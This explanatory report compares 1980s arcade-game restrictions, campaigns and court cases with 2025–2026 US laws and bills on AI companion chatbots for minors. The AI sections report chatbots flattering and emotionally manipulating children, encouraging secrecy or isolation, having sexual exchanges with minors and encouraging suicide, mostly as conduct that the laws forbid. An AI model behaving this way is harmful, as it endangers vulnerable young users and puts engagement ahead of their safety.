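Ronnie Lamm, a mother of two and the president of a council of parent-teacher associations, led the best-documented local campaign, in Brookhaven, on Long Island. She first won a six-month halt to new permits for the games and wanted to ban them completely, according to 2 Warps to Neptune's *TV News Story, 1981* (2013). In December 1982 the town passed a permanent law that limited how close the games could be to schools and playgrounds and when people could play them. The town also began counting and taxing individual machines.

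On *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, about a week after the law passed, Lamm said she had not seen a major problem at first. Her objections grew when school officials told the community that games were appearing everywhere, including laundromats, and that children who cut school had somewhere warm to go. She doubted that a 16-year-old who was giving out change and minding the washing machines could also supervise ten children around three video games.

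After reading more and hearing from people as far away as Japan and Australia, Lamm began to worry about the games themselves. She compared their violence with that of Saturday morning television. She also said people had stopped communicating with one another and that children at the machines were "responding to machinery, not to people."

In 1982, critics of video games complained that a child playing Pac-Man was not talking to anyone. Critics of AI companions now make a similar complaint, but a child using a companion is having a conversation of a kind, and they worry that it will replace conversations with people.

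The Brookhaven law dealt with supervision, the problem Lamm had started with, and addressed none of her later objections about violence or communication. Another critic on the program, Rabbi Steven Fink, believed that video games taught children to "kill or be killed" and would lead them to treat people as things. Yet he opposed strict government regulation and wanted parents to supervise their children, with some help from local zoning. Judging by what the leading critics said about the games, one would expect much harsher laws than these two wanted or got, apart from Lamm's early hope of a ban.

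### What the trade accepted and what it fought

The companies accepted some rules. Glen Braswell, the director of the Amusement Game Manufacturers Association, told *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* that zoning was a local decision and that residential areas did not need game rooms. He had no objection to a school-hours curfew in a town with a truancy problem, and his association had helped pass one in San Francisco.

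Braswell would not accept age limits, which he called "emotional." He said there was no distinction between players of different ages and argued that the Constitution required a reasonable relationship between a rule and its purpose. In the Mesquite case, another trade group had told the Supreme Court that the industry would be "grievously crippled" if the age limit stood.

Treating the rules differently made obvious commercial sense. A teenager who could not play at eleven in the morning could come back at four in the afternoon, but a 15-year-old had to wait a year in Nashua and six years in Willingboro. An investment analyst of the time said boys and young men between 8 and 18 made up most of the market. Zoning could even help an established arcade by making it harder for a competitor to open nearby, although Braswell did not say so.

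Atari, then the best-known company in the business, also tried persuasion. In March 1982 it launched a "Community Awareness Program," which gave distributors a 17-minute film and a position paper to present to local officials and parents. In public, an Atari vice president spoke of a duty to educate communities and of solutions everyone could live with. Atari was blunter with distributors, telling them that the bad publicity came from citizens' "need to blame someone other than themselves" for the behavior of the young. Arcade Blogger's *Atari Community Awareness Program* (2020) reproduces both statements but found no record of whether the campaign worked.

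Arcade owners answered the complaints in different ways. The Kentucky Historical Society describes one in Paducah who stressed good lighting and supervision, and another in Lexington who held a Pac-Man tournament for a women's charity. In Burlington, Kentucky, 221 residents petitioned a court to close an arcade after a mother said her son had spent fifty dollars there. Its co-owner, Kathy Kirby, said he had spent eight dollars and that she had barred him when his mother asked. Kirby had also told her attendants to watch for alcohol and drugs, and she complained that people assumed her game room was like all the others.

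### The surgeon general speaks and retracts

C. Everett Koop, the US surgeon general, was the most prominent official to voice the alarm, though only for about a day. On November 9, 1982, he was in Pittsburgh to lecture on family violence when someone asked whether video games led to violence, and he said yes. He blamed the games for tension, sleeplessness and "aberrations of childhood behavior," according to an Associated Press report that The Michigan Daily ran the next day as *Surg. Gen. attacks video craze* (1982). Koop admitted that he had no scientific evidence but predicted that statistics would come soon, according to another report from the time, quoted in Bunk's *When the Surgeon General Warned About Pac-Man*.

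Atari's chief executive, Raymond Kassar, immediately said the company was appalled, and other firms and trade groups wired complaints. Koop later recalled that the health department had two lawsuits on its desk by the next morning. He withdrew the remark that day, calling it "off-the-cuff" and a purely personal judgment without accumulated scientific evidence behind it. Multinational Monitor's *Video Games Under Fire* reports that the industry was delighted. A spokesman for an electronics trade association called Koop's comments "on balance very helpful" because they had given it a chance to clear the air.

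The remark was less spontaneous than the retraction suggests. A letter from December 1981 shows that Koop was already concerned about the psychological effects of video games (National Library of Medicine, 1981). In a note on the Pittsburgh lecture, which accompanies the National Library of Medicine's *Family Violence*, Koop wrote that he had made many of the same comments to a meeting of pediatricians two weeks earlier, and that they had taken them in stride. He described the press chasing him to his plane but did not say that he had been wrong. In November 1982 Koop gave up the claim to speak for science and for the Public Health Service, but there is no sign that he changed his mind.

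The retraction did not settle the matter in the towns either, and Brookhaven passed its permanent law about six weeks later. A rule about how far a machine should be from a school did not depend on whether the games made children violent.

### National bans in Asia

Four Asian governments went much further than any American state. In late 1982, Multinational Monitor listed Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines as having outlawed arcade games that year, though at least two of the dates are wrong.

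The Philippines banned video machines in November 1981. President Ferdinand Marcos had already banned pinball and slot machines by decree in 1974, and the government's *Letter of Instructions No. 1176* (1981) treated video machines as another gambling device that corrupted schoolchildren. This extended the pinball ban to Space Invaders, even though the game paid its players nothing. Owners had 15 days to dismantle their machines, destroy them or hand them to the military. Those who didn't comply faced a fine and up to 12 years in prison. The operators' association appealed unsuccessfully, saying it employed 21,200 workers.

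According to GameIndustry.ph's *The Philippine Video Game Arcade Ban of 1981*, the ban lasted until Marcos fell from power in 1986, and the authorities enforced it mostly in Manila. The ban's end is little evidence of whether the fears had faded, because the government that imposed it fell for other reasons.

On October 5, 1982, Malaysia stopped imports of arcade machines and gave operators a year to close. The country had 1,614 machines at the time. A consumer group in Penang had sent the government a six-page memorandum two months earlier. The group's complaints about violence, wasted money and neglected homework would have been familiar in Brookhaven. It also feared that video games would displace Malaysia's traditional games, which it considered culturally, socially and mentally superior.

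Singapore's video-game centers closed at the end of August 1983. The owners of the roughly 64 centers had to sell more than 1,200 machines at heavy losses, according to Remember Singapore's *Those Years When We Played Arcade Games Together* (2016). Private clubs could keep machines for their members. Other players rented computer terminals in shops for a dollar or two an hour, and sales of home consoles rose sharply, so the ban moved much of the playing elsewhere. Multinational Monitor's inclusion of Singapore on its list in 1982 may refer to a lesser measure, because Singapore's broadcaster banned video-game advertisements from television that year, as Teo (2025) notes in *Singapore's evolving approach to regulating video games*.

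Teo calls the Singapore arcade ban brief. It lasted about a decade at most, since arcades were back in the 1990s, in the hundreds according to Remember Singapore. The complete ban gave way to much the same school-hours rule that the American trade had been willing to accept. The Singapore Police Force's *Licensing Conditions for Operating an Amusement Centre* requires operators to check ages at the door and to keep anyone under 16 from playing video games before 6:30 p.m. on school days.

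The length of Malaysia's ban is unclear. Indonesia's ban is even more doubtful, because the evidence for it is a passing mention in a list that contains mistakes. The two national bans whose end dates are known were far stricter than anything in the United States, but both were shorter than New York's ban on pinball.

### What became of the arcade rules

In Long Beach, an arcade ordinance lost force without anyone repealing it. The Los Angeles Times' *L. B. Reviews Law Targeting Video Games* reported that the city's 1982 law was still on the books in 1988. The city prosecutor thought it was probably unconstitutional. The police chief thought it was unenforceable and pointed out that its list of "amusement devices" did not include video games. Some liquor stores followed the rule anyway, and one owner unplugged his three machines during the school day. A councilman wanted to make the law stricter,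 but the city's zoning administrator said the council might repeal it.

A retired narcotics agent proposed Marshfield's arcade game ban in 1982 because he considered the games addictive, and the ban survived a court challenge the following year. Residents voted to keep it in 1994 and again in 2011, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Massachusetts town lifts arcade game ban*. They repealed it in 2014 by 203 votes to 175, according to Engadget's *Massachusetts town lifts 32-year ban on arcade games* (2014). Forgetfulness cannot explain why the ban lasted, since voters twice chose to keep it long after the national Pac-Man craze had ended.

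The bans in Marshfield, Kokomo and Oakland are probably not typical. They made the news because they had lasted so long, and a town that quietly dropped its arcade rules in 1985 would have attracted no reporters. San Francisco repealed its rules at some point, but for most of the 1982 ordinances, any record of an ending is hard to find. The known cases show how long a restriction could last, but they are a poor basis for estimating how long one usually did.

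These rules may also have lapsed because arcades were disappearing, not just because the fear passed. By July 1983 newspapers were predicting that arcade profits would fall 25 to 30 percent nationwide, and the Kentucky Historical Society attributes the decline mainly to too many arcades and high running costs. A town with no arcade has no reason to enforce an arcade ordinance, or even to repeal it. Laws restricting AI companions would lapse in this way only if the companions lost their users.

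The games moved into the home, where zoning and closing times did not apply, and a new alarm followed. In December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl opened hearings on violence in video games. The main examples were *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game, and *Night Trap*, a game built from filmed scenes of young women under attack. This time the complaint was about what was on the screen. The senators told the industry to set up a credible ratings system or the government would do it.

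The companies chose to rate their games themselves, and in 1994 they founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which assigns each game an age category and describes its content on the package. The board still operates more than thirty years later. Like the school-hours curfew in San Francisco, the ratings were a restriction the industry could accept, because companies could still make violent games and parents could decide who played them.

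## Laws, bills and company limits on AI companions, 2025 and 2026

Unlike the arcade ordinances of 1982, which mostly regulated places, the laws that American states have passed on AI companions since 2025 mostly regulate the product: what a chatbot may say to a child, what the company must disclose, and what it must do when a user mentions suicide. These laws seem less likely than the ordinances to fall into disuse, because they apply across whole states and some large companies support them. Courts could still strike down the stricter ones, or a federal law could override them.

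### The first laws: notices and crisis protocols

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, is typical of the early laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses," can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose it is sold for, it probably includes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The law exempts customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice-operated speakers.

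A company has to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It cannot offer the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring suicidal users to a crisis line. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind that user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027 it must report each year how often it referred users to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

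SB 243's protections for minors depend on the company knowing a user's age, but the law does not require the company to find out. A 14-year-old who enters a false birth date may get none of these protections. The law also does not stop a chatbot from acting as a user's girlfriend between reminders.

New York had a similar law in effect by November 2025. According to WSHU (2025), it requires the three-hour reminder for users in general, and its fines help pay for suicide prevention programs.

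By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws of this kind. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found four duties that recur in them, though only the first two appear in all twelve:

- **Disclosure.** Companies must tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI system.
- **Crisis protocols.** Companies must detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help.
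- **Extra protection for minors.** Every state except New York and Rhode Island had this. It usually means reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for staying longer, along with controls for parents.
- **No posing as a professional.** Several states forbid a chatbot to present itself as a licensed therapist or other mental health professional.

Washington State forbids chatbots to claim to be human, whether the user is an adult or a child. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia does so where there is a risk of sexually explicit content. Oregon requires companies to draw on clinical expertise when deciding what a chatbot does if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis number. Only the laws in California, New York and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026. The other nine take effect in 2027.

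The rules are patchy, as expected from the forecast, but less so than the arcade ordinances. A teenager who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts should get a crisis referral under any of the twelve laws.

Unlike the other eleven, Connecticut forbids a company to offer a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A language model can produce almost anything if a user pushes it hard enough, so a strict reading of this test might exclude nearly every companion. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test, AB 1064, in 2025. Newsom vetoed it but promised to develop another bill the following year, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

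### California's risk assessments and audits

The new bill was SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It passed the state senate by 39 votes to 0 and the assembly by 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It replaces the parts of SB 243 that dealt with users known to be minors.

From July 1, 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion in California. According to the official digest, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the assessment must include the results of any tests for each kind of harm the law lists. Independent auditors then check whether the company has complied, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf.

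Senator Padilla's office's *A Victory for Children* lists further duties. For minors, notifications are off by default, and there are limits on time and on how much the chatbot remembers between conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must alert a parent to a credible threat of imminent self-harm. They can also be held liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery, and replies that encourage a child to rely on the chatbot and withdraw from family and friends.

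The bill lost several provisions in the legislature. Earlier versions of the digest include punitive damages, a yearly public report on the audits, and a general duty to make sure that a companion does not pose an unreasonable risk to minors. They also required auditors to send every report to the state attorney general. Padilla's office still describes the findings as going to the attorney general, but under the enacted version the attorney general has to request a report, for cause, and keep it confidential. The audits could produce good evidence about how often companions give children harmful replies, but outside researchers would see it only if a company chose to publish it.

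OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored the vetoed bill, had jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots.

### New York's twelve barred features

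New York's second law is the most detailed attempt so far to regulate how a chatbot behaves toward children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and by its text it takes effect on January 1, 2027. (Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1 instead, and warns that an approval memo might have changed the date.)

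The law covers far more than products sold as companions. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses," even if it cannot sustain a relationship. The law exempts companies' internal systems. It also exempts chatbots for customer service, research or technical help, but only if they cannot discuss anything else. On its face, the definition includes ChatGPT and its competitors, although no court or regulator has yet confirmed that reading.

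A company may not provide a minor with a chatbot that does any of the following:

1. Suggests that it is human or alive, or that it has feelings.
2. Claims a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority.
3. Presents replies as its own opinions, or makes emotional appeals.
4. Flatters the user.
5. Raises the user's emotions without being asked.
6. Uses health or personal information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before.
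7. Deceives minors about being a machine without feelings.
8. Simulates companionship in some other way that the attorney general's regulations identify.
9. Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
10. Encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from suitable adults.
11. Puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its safety limits.
12. Produces sexually explicit material.

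Few people would defend a chatbot that did the things in items 9 to 12. The first eight items go further, because together they remove most of what makes a chatbot a companion. A 15-year-old in New York will still be able to use a general-purpose chatbot, but it will not be allowed to act as a friend.

Some of these rules could also affect harmless conversations. If a student asks whether an essay is good, the reply "I think the opening is strong" is arguably both an opinion and flattery. If the student mentions on Monday that a grandparent is ill, the chatbot is not allowed to use that fact on Tuesday. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck says several categories leave open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

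Adults who want a chatbot with a personality will also have to verify their age, because the law lets a company offer the barred features only to users whose age it has checked. Until the attorney general writes rules, each company must offer more than one verification method, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The company must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

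Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The first version of the bill would have let injured users sue for punitive damages, according to Bot Mutiny. California's bill also lost its punitive damages provision. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, still called New York's youth AI protections the strongest in the country, and said the industry had "killed or gutted" chatbot bills in other states.

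### The GUARD Act and the KIDS Act

The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in autumn 2025, would go further than the laws in California and New York by banning minors from AI companions entirely. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

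The U.S. House version of the *GUARD Act* (2026) would ban minors only from companions, defined as chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. But it would require age checks for nearly every chatbot. When the law took effect, companies would have to freeze all existing accounts until each user proved their age with a government ID or another reliable method. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Every chatbot would also have to state that it is not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. Each violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $100,000. Companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that solicit minors for sexual conduct or encourage suicide would face criminal fines of up to the same amount.

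The KIDS Act, which the House passed by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, 2026, is broader and milder. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that it would require online platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children and to provide new parental controls, including for chatbots. Several senators thought it too weak. In early August, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes this as setting up a clash with the House package.

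Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

Bipartisan proposals for companions also now include alternatives to a ban. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which relies on safety duties and tools for parents, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Senators Kim and Husted proposed a bill that would forbid companion chatbots from having romantic interactions with children and require parental safeguards, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Both bills are closer to California's approach than to the GUARD Act's.

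The House text of the GUARD Act would preserve state laws that protect users at least as well as it does. The KIDS Act would also allow stricter state laws, and Representative Frank Pallone, who negotiated the compromise, called it "a floor, not the ceiling." But a Senate draft on AI in general would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Depending on its final wording, a general override could also cover state laws on children's chatbots and end them while public alarm was still strong.

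### What companies did themselves

Character.AI restricted minors before most of these laws existed. In October 2025, about a year after Sewell Setzer's mother sued, it announced that it would limit users under 18 to two hours a day and then end open-ended chat for them. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) reports that many young users posted on forums about their grief at losing "the only 'person' who listens." Critics of companions can read that grief as evidence of dependence, but it is also a harm caused by the ban, at least for teenagers who had nobody else to talk to.

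Character.AI's decision is some evidence against the forecast, but not all companies have done the same. Psychiatric Times describes other companies as less scrupulous, citing flirtatious conversations between Meta's chatbot and children. A voluntary limit at one company may send teenagers to another, much as Singapore's arcade ban sent players to rented computers.

*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are also pushing for wording in the laws that would exempt some of their key products. The coin-operated game trade was similarly selective in 1982 about which rules it would accept.

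Britain's planned ban for under-18s is much narrower than New York's law because it covers only chatbots that primarily offer sexual or romantic role-play. It probably wouldn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that a teenager used for romantic role-play.

### How the new measures compare with the arcade rules

Some of these measures are access limits, which keep people under a given age from using a product. Others are design rules, which govern what the product may do. The table pairs each kind of measure with its nearest counterpart for coin-operated games.

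| Kind of measure | AI companions | Coin-operated games |
|---|---|---|
| Access limit | GUARD Act: no companions for under-18s. Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s | Minimum ages of 16 in Nashua, 17 in Mesquite without a parent, and 21 in Willingboro |
| Time limit | California: default limits that only a parent can change | School-hours rules in Boston and San Francisco |
| Design rule | New York: twelve barred features | California's ban on games in which chance predominated |
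| Disclosure | Notices that the chatbot is not human | Content ratings on video games, from 1994 |
| Crisis duty | Referral to a crisis line; in California, notice to parents | No close counterpart; some arcades had attendants who watched for trouble |
| Risk assessment and audit | California, from July 2027 | No close counterpart |

Of the restrictions on arcades and AI companions, the access limits are the most alike as written, but they work differently. An arcade attendant could see that a customer was about twelve, but a chatbot company can't see its users, so to enforce an age limit for children it has to check everyone's identity, including adults'.

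Because of the flipper, pinball eventually fell outside California's rule against games of chance. A company can likewise redesign its chatbot to comply with New York's law, but the chatbot would then no longer be a companion for minors.

The crisis duties are new because a chatbot receives the user's own words, while a Pac-Man machine could not detect that a player was thinking about suicide. A legislature can therefore reasonably ask a chatbot company to respond to what users write.

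California's risk assessments also change who has to produce evidence. In 1982 critics of video games had to produce it, and Surgeon General Koop, one of those critics, had none. Under SB 1119 the company must examine the risk before the product goes on sale, even if nobody has yet shown that the product harms anyone.

### Privacy, breadth and parental choice

Privacy objections are strongest against the GUARD Act. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that ID checks endanger the privacy and free speech of adults as well as children, and that young people easily get around many other age checks. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* says users would have to identify themselves every time they talked to a companion. The House text is milder and calls for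 a check when someone opens an account, with periodic reviews after that. It also forbids companies to sell or share the data, which limits misuse but does not remove the risk of a leak.

California avoids much of this problem. Under a separate state law, an app requests the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store, so the chatbot company doesn't need to collect an ID from every user. The age bracket is only as reliable as the age someone entered when setting up the phone, but this approach seems better than freezing every account in the country.

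Critics have a good case that New York's law is too broad. The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) opposed an earlier draft of the law and warned that it would effectively shut minors out of educational and general-purpose tools. Similarly, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects companies facing large fines under the GUARD Act to block minors entirely instead of working out which conversations are allowed.

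A narrow law can miss the products involved in the worst cases. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, which a law limited to dedicated companion apps would not have covered. The GUARD Act's definition might not cover it either, since OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT for friendship or therapy. This is the best argument for New York's broad definition, though it doesn't justify every item on New York's list. The state could cover general-purpose chatbots and still let them remember that a student's grandparent is ill.

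Supporters of the federal ban reply that the danger justifies a blunt rule. According to The Record, the bill's sponsors say chatbots have had sexual exchanges with minors and encouraged some to kill themselves. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, calls the features New York has now outlawed "reckless endangerment of our children" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). ITIF answers that many young people use companions as tutors or coaches or to practice social skills, and that most don't confuse them with friends. If both sides are right about the users they describe, a ban would protect some children and take something useful from others, and how many children are in each group matters more than either side's examples.

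ITIF points out that the GUARD Act also would not let parents consent to a child's use of a companion, and that it would apply the same rule to a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old. The bill is stricter about parental consent than the Mesquite ordinance, which let a younger child into the arcade with a parent or guardian. ITIF's Ambrose would prefer better parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms, and regards bans and age verification as failed ideas borrowed from social media policy.

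Parental controls have critics too. Mullin (2026) objects to another federal bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. When Newsom signed California's new laws on chatbots and social media, he said parents "can't compete with the engineering." California's compromise is to set protective defaults and let parents change them. This answers the objection better than a ban does, because it gives families a choice and still protects children whose parents never open the settings.

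### Are these laws likely to lapse?

Young people's use of chatbots is growing, so these laws are unlikely to lapse for lack of anything to regulate, as many arcade ordinances probably did. But the design rules describe the chatbots of 2026, so they could miss new products, as Long Beach's list of devices missed video games.

So far, legislators have revised the rules quickly and only to make them stricter. California replaced SB 243's duties toward minors with stricter ones after eleven months. New York's second law came about a year after its first took effect. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because the alarm has not yet faded and most of the twelve laws have not taken effect.

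The enforcers are also more powerful than they were in the 1980s. In 1982, local police often had to look for truants in liquor stores and laundromats. State attorneys general have lawyers, can seek large penalties and have a reason to want publicity. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under existing consumer protection laws. In California, annual reports and audits will give officials and companies regular work under the law even when chatbots are not in the news.

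Large companies have a reason to keep some of these rules. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), says companies that spend money on protections generally want their competitors to face the same requirements. Industry support has also kept the 1994 video-game ratings in use. Parsons expects lawsuits if later laws become more restrictive.

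Disclosure and crisis duties are therefore the most likely to survive. They cost companies little, all twelve states have them, and the critics object mainly to other measures. California's audits also have a good chance if companies continue to accept them. A national ban on companions for minors would be harder to defend in court if Congress passed one. New York's rules on opinions, flattery and memory are the most likely to stay on the books but rarely be enforced, like the Long Beach ordinance, because they forbid many harmless replies and only one office can bring a case.

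## How courts have judged the restrictions

Past rulings seem to give mixed support to the forecast that judges will cut back restrictions on AI companions. Courts ruled against the Los Angeles pinball ban in 1974 and Mesquite's age limit in 1980, and the US Supreme Court held in 2011, long after the arcade scare had ended, that video games are speech. But other judges upheld arcade rules in the early 1980s, including a town's total ban. The outcome for AI companions depends heavily on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, which courts have barely begun to decide.

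### Three levels of scrutiny

American judges are not supposed to ask whether a law is wise. They ask whether the government has a good enough reason for it, and the standard depends on what the law restricts. There are three levels of scrutiny:

- Rational basis, the weakest, applies to ordinary business regulation. The law needs a legitimate purpose and a reasonable connection to that purpose, and the challenger has to prove that one of them is missing.
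- Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech without regard to its content, among others. The government must have an important interest and must not burden much more speech than it needs to.
- Strict scrutiny applies to laws that restrict speech because of its content, or that restrict some other fundamental right. The government must have a compelling interest, and the law must be narrowly drawn to serve it.

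Courts usually uphold a city's limit on the number of game machines in a laundromat under rational basis review, but they usually strike down a state's ban on selling certain stories to children under strict scrutiny. Lawyers therefore argue a great deal about which standard applies, and especially about whether the restricted product is speech under the First Amendment.

### Los Angeles: a ban with nothing left to ban

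Three people challenged the Los Angeles pinball ban: an operator of coin-operated games, the owner of a bowling center, and an assistant dean of the UCLA law school who sometimes visited such places. They won without claiming that pinball was speech.

The 1939 measure had two main parts. One banned mechanical games of chance. Both sides agreed that this part was void because California's state law on gambling machines kept cities from passing their own. The other part banned pin games, marble games, claw machines and similar devices without mentioning chance, and its wording covered flipper machines.

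The Supreme Court of California ruled 5–2 that this second part did not cover flipper machines either. The measure appeared in the municipal code under "Gambling, Fraud and Deceit," and the majority reasoned that voters in 1939 could not have meant to ban games of skill that nobody had yet invented. State law dealt with pinball machines that ran on chance.

The majority added that even if the voters had meant to ban games of skill, the ban would be unconstitutional because it arbitrarily singled out a few of them. Justice Burke dissented. He thought there were good reasons to single out pinball, because the machines tempted children, wasted their time and money, were easy to convert to gambling, and gave players none of the exercise they would get from baseball or archery. Those reasons would probably have satisfied an ordinary rational-basis test, so the majority's stronger argument was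 its reading of what the voters intended.

### What the courts decided about Mesquite

*Aladdin's Castle, Inc. v. the City of Mesquite* (1980), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and several neighboring states, describes a dispute over an arcade that Aladdin's Castle planned for a shopping mall in Mesquite. In April 1976 the city council exempted arcades like it from the city's age limit. The company signed a ten-year lease and spent $80,000 on the premises. The city manager then refused a license because the police chief had concluded that the company's parent, Bally, was part of the mafia. Federal prosecutors had charged Bally and its president with racketeering and gambling offenses, but both had been acquitted.

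A Texas court found no mafia connection and ordered the city to issue the license. Less than a month later, the council repealed the exemption. The arcade could now open, but nobody under 17 could play there without a parent or guardian. Aladdin's expected to make $20,000 a year without the age limit and to lose $23,680 a year with it.

The city had very little evidence for the rule. It showed that young people gathered at arcades, that police had arrested several truants at arcades other than Aladdin's, and that one of the truants was in the free school lunch program. The federal trial judge called this evidence "incredibly slender reeds" but upheld the age limit under rational-basis review.

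The appeals court reversed that decision and called the rule "arbitrary and irrational." Preventing truancy did not justify keeping a 16-year-old out of an arcade on a Saturday. The city also said it wanted to protect children from drug dealers and gamblers, but it had no evidence that such people came to the arcades. The judges thought any who did would follow the children to the parking lot or the beach.

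The judges said the rule would also fail strict scrutiny because it restricted young people's freedom to associate with one another. They thought parents should decide whether a child could go to an arcade alone. They considered whether children's special vulnerability might justify the age limit, but found it impossible to conclude that a coin-operated game was a "physical, mental, or moral threat." A state defending a law on AI companions could accept this and argue that chatbots are different because some have discussed suicide with children. Even this ruling, the most favorable to the arcades, therefore leaves room for a law that protects children from a danger the state can demonstrate.

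When Mesquite appealed to the US Supreme Court, a justice asked whether playing the games was in itself harmful to children (transcript of oral argument, *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle, Inc*, U.S. Supreme Court, 1981). The city attorney, Elland Archer, replied, "I don't think that's our position," and did not know of any evidence that it was harmful. He said the city was worried about children spending money they could not afford, and about drugs, fights and runaways at the arcades. When a justice asked why the worry about money would not also apply to miniature golf, Archer said that police officers could at least see a golf course as they drove by.

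The U.S. Supreme Court never ruled on the age limit, though accounts of the case often say it struck the limit down. In *City of Mesquite v. Aladdin's Castle, Inc.*, decided in February 1982, the Court reversed the appeals court's finding that a different clause was too vague. That clause told the police chief to look into an applicant's "connections with criminal elements."

The justices sent the question of the age limit back to the appeals court, which had relied on both the US and the Texas constitutions. If the Texas constitution was enough to defeat the age limit, the justices did not need to decide the federal question. United Press International's *Supreme Court avoids decision on letting minors enter arcades* (1982) reported that the court had "sidestepped" the dispute and that Justices White and Powell had wanted to settle it.

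Back in the appeals court, a majority of the judges first ruled that the age limit violated the Texas constitution. The city objected that this went beyond what the Supreme Court had asked, and the judges withdrew the opinion. The Fifth Circuit's *Aladdin's Castle, Inc. v. The City of Mesquite* (1983) explained only that the judges in 1980 had not considered the Texas constitution separately, and said the 1980 opinion still stood. So the age limit lost in court, but the case set no nationwide precedent on whether a city may keep children out of arcades.

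### The arcade rules that survived

Eight days after the Supreme Court's decision, a federal judge in New York upheld a limit on video games. A company wanted to open a restaurant in Queens with forty dining tables, each with a built-in video game. The city allowed restaurants up to four machines and counted any restaurant with more as an arcade, which zoning kept out of most neighborhoods.

In *America's Best Family Showplace v. City of New York* (1982), the company argued that video games were speech, as films are. The US District Court for the Eastern District of New York disagreed, comparing the games to pinball, chess and baseball and calling them "pure entertainment with no informational element." The city therefore had to show only a rational basis for its limit of four machines. The judge admitted that the limit was somewhat arbitrary, but accepted noise and congestion as sufficient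 reasons for it.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court took a similar view in *Caswell v. Licensing Commission for Brockton* (1983). Frank Caswell had applied for licenses for 75 video games in a building near a shopping mall. He promised carpets to absorb the noise, no seats, to discourage loitering, and an off-duty police officer in the parking area. To show that the games were speech, he submitted an affidavit describing the plot of Space Invaders, in which the player shoots down attackers before they destroy the player's bases. The judges thought any ideas this communicated were "purely inconsequential." They also rejected the freedom of association argument that had succeeded in the Mesquite case.

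The judges did tell the licensing commission to reconsider Caswell's request for the licenses. Its chairman had apparently wanted proof that the arcade would improve the city, but state law allowed a refusal only if the arcade would make things worse.

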